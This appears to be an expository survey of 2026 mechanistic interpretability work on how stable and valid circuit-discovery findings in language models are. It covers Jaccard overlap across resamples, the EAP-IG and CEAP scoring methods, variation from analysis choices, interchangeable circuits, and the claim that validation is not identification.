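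The mechanism can change during training even within one model. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, after 143,000, but Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads controlled agreement early on and a different head controlled it later. The neurons were more stable. At step 18,000, the smallest set of neurons that passed a 50% threshold for necessity and sufficiency had 21 members, and 18 of them were still in the equivalent set at the end of training. A circuit verified in one version of a model therefore needs to be tested again after further training, even if the behaviour looks the same.

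### How much circuits change when the data change

All these tests start from a fixed circuit, so they don't show whether different discovery prompts would have led to the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap resamples of the data for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two small Llama models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average index was 0.561.

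This overlap is lower than researchers might hope, but some of the circuits were tiny. In one Llama model, they had between 3 and 33 connections. Two circuits with seven connections each, five of them shared, have a Jaccard index of only 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much a connection's effect varied between prompts in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they calculated the effects exactly, and often larger than the mean when they estimated them with gradients. If it is half the mean, averaging over 140 prompts gives a standard error of only about 4% of the mean. Much of the instability may therefore come from connections with nearly equal effects around the cutoff, where a small error decides which ones enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

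One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is demanding for lists of ten features, since two lists that share nine features have an index of 0.82 and two that share eight have an index of 0.67.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that part of the instability comes from the scoring method. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original and measures the gradient at each step. It then scores each connection by multiplying the total change in its activation by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds the products.

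Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps and then stays constant, and the gradients for the two steps are 0.5 and 0.1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives a score of 4 × 0.3, or 1.2. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1, or 2.0. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on samples of 1,000 prompts, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

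Differences between templates remained even with a better score. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement prompt in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. The researchers argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express a task in countless ways. Training models with fewer nonzero weights made circuits for different templates more alike, but it did the same to circuits for different tasks, so it didn't clearly help.

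These results seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, who paraphrased the prompts and found circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. One likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. An average over many templates can be stable even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

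*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* shows how this can happen by mixing addition problems with the questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The two separate circuits shared 28% of its connections, while 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit would pass a held-out test on the same mixture even though it joins two mechanisms. To guard against this, the researchers group prompts with similar attribution patterns and find a circuit for each group.

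### Choices that change the finding

Two researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same model and prompts because they analyse them differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small. Before the main experiment, Mahale registered a plan to combine published options for the discovery method, the replacement activations, the output measure, the size threshold and other settings. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

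A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) in the late layers.

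Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they implicated, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs. The figure for random circuits of matching sizes was 38.2%, so the discovery methods had found something real, but not enough to settle where the behaviour occurs. The study covers one model and one task, and the surviving combinations were unbalanced, with just over half coming from one output measure.

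A choice that seems too minor to report, such as how to break ties, can have a larger effect. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model, and the two models' lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads tied, and the software chose the lower-numbered one, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

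The same thing could happen with sparse features. Mao and colleagues' recurrence counts, for example, are whole numbers and can easily tie at the cutoff. If several features tie for tenth place, the researcher can repeat the test with different choices among them and report whether the causal gap changes.

Sheng and Fu's results also show why an overlap score needs a random baseline. When they repeated the extraction in the same model, groups of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, close to the stability threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest. But random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 in the model with 75% of its weights at zero. Other findings were more robust. For example, the ranking of training conditions by circuit size was the same whether the researchers treated two parts of each attention head as one unit or as separate units.

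### One mechanism or several

Researchers disagree about what unstable circuits imply. One view is that if a slightly different sample or a reasonable change of settings would have produced different features, researchers have no good reason to call the ones they found the cause of the behaviour. Passing an ablation test still shows that those features have an effect, but it gives no reason to prefer them to another set that would also have passed.

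*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different lists of connections can describe the same mechanism. It examines 75 circuits for the copying task, found with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. The researchers varied word frequency and ran the search on three separate samples for each condition. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency range had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet across the models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its range averaged 99.0 to 101.7% of its accuracy on the sample it was found on.

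The researchers then took the connections that appeared in only one condition and added them to the connections shared by all five. The added connections improved accuracy on words of other frequencies by 81 to 97% as much as on words of their own frequency, depending on the model. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words of their own frequency. Connections found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except possibly in the smallest model. The circuits therefore seem to share a core set of connections and differ in parts that can replace one another.

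Mahale objects that circuits for the same mechanism should make the same mistakes. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but this is close to what chance would produce. Two circuits that each get 90% of prompts right would agree this way on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

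The objection weakens one piece of evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which reports raw agreement of 78 to 93% without correcting for chance, but it has less force against the transfer results. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that can hardly do a task can't show whether there is one mechanism for it. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, but these were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on which few prompts they got wrong. The studies also varied different things, and circuits found by one method on different prompts may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not.

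Testing whether each circuit works on the other's prompts is the most useful way to settle the question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked that this test can detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer score of −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 between word frequencies. The task was artificial and the models were very small, so the test might still miss a subtler division in a large model.

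For sparse features, a researcher could find list A on one template and list B on another, then ablate each on held-out prompts from both. These invented results show the change in the answer's log-probability:

| Ablation | If there is one mechanism | If there are two |
|---|---|---|
| List A on template A | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| List A on template B | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| List B on template A | −1.4 | −0.2 |
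| List B on template B | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If both lists work on both templates, ablating them together can indicate whether their features share a path. A combined effect of about −1.6 would suggest that they do, and that removing either list already blocks it. A combined effect near −3 would suggest parallel paths that both contribute. Random controls of the same combined size would show how much of the larger effect comes from editing more features.

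The evidence that circuits are interchangeable comes mainly from connections between attention heads and MLPs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits of sparse features are interchangeable too. Until someone tests this, a researcher can repeat discovery on several samples and look for features that appear in most of the resulting lists, like the units that survived all of Masiak and colleagues' repeated searches.

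### Why a replicated effect doesn't identify the mechanism

Even if the same ten features pass on new prompts, templates and topics, another explanation may fit the results equally well. Lin and Liu (2026) make this point in *Position*: "Validation is not identification." An ablation measures what changed, but to conclude that only one explanation fits, a researcher must also assume, for example, that no other features could have the same effect.

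Two sparse dictionaries can split the same activation into different features and still give the same ablation result. Suppose a model's activation is (2, 2) whenever it represents "accountant". One dictionary has a single "accountant" feature with direction (1, 1) and activation 2. Another has a "finance" feature with direction (1, 0) and an "occupation" feature with direction (0, 1), each with activation 2. Ablating the single feature and ablating the pair both subtract (2, 2), so they change the output by the same amount.

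Holding out more prompts about accountants won't help, but a prompt about banks might, because its activation could be (2, 0). If "finance" and "occupation" can vary separately and have different effects on later features, the dictionary with two features describes the model better. This is a practical concern. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

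They propose that any paper making a causal claim list its assumptions and say what evidence would count against each. For a test of ten features, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The output measure captures the behaviour | The answer's probability changes, but the text the model writes does not |
| The edit works through routes the model normally uses | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their normal range |
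| No other features do the same job | A list with no features in common has the same effect on the same prompts |
| The dictionary has the right units | A larger dictionary splits a feature into parts with different effects |

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions. In five, they judged that a score such as faithfulness had replaced the missing argument. They extended the audit to 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is, although the logical point doesn't depend on it.

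One objection is that researchers would fill such sections with standard phrases, but requiring a specific observation against each assumption makes that harder. Another objection is that some interpretability work is engineering and needs no causal theory. Lin and Liu accept this for papers that don't make causal claims.

A test can also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish between explanations. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish nurses' biographies from professors'. Gender matched profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 63% accurate on balanced data. The researchers then used a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features that influence the classifier and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. Ablating 55 features raised accuracy to 88.5%, and further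 training raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

This result may not show that SAE features capture the concept of gender as the model uses it. Critics repeated the experiment but ablated only the ten features from the SAE on the token embeddings. Accuracy was 85.6%, slightly better than the 84% from ablating the other 45. The critics also deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training texts. A classifier trained on the first layer's activations then reached 93.7% without any SAE.

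The critics object that features for individual words would have been enough to pass the test, so we can't tell from the result whether the SAE found anything more abstract. They don't conclude that SHIFT fails. Marks and colleagues would have had the same problem with ten times as many held-out biographies, because deleting the words would have worked on those too. A more informative test would use a behaviour that deleting words can't correct. The critics suggest looking for features that make a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, prefer flattering answers to correct ones.
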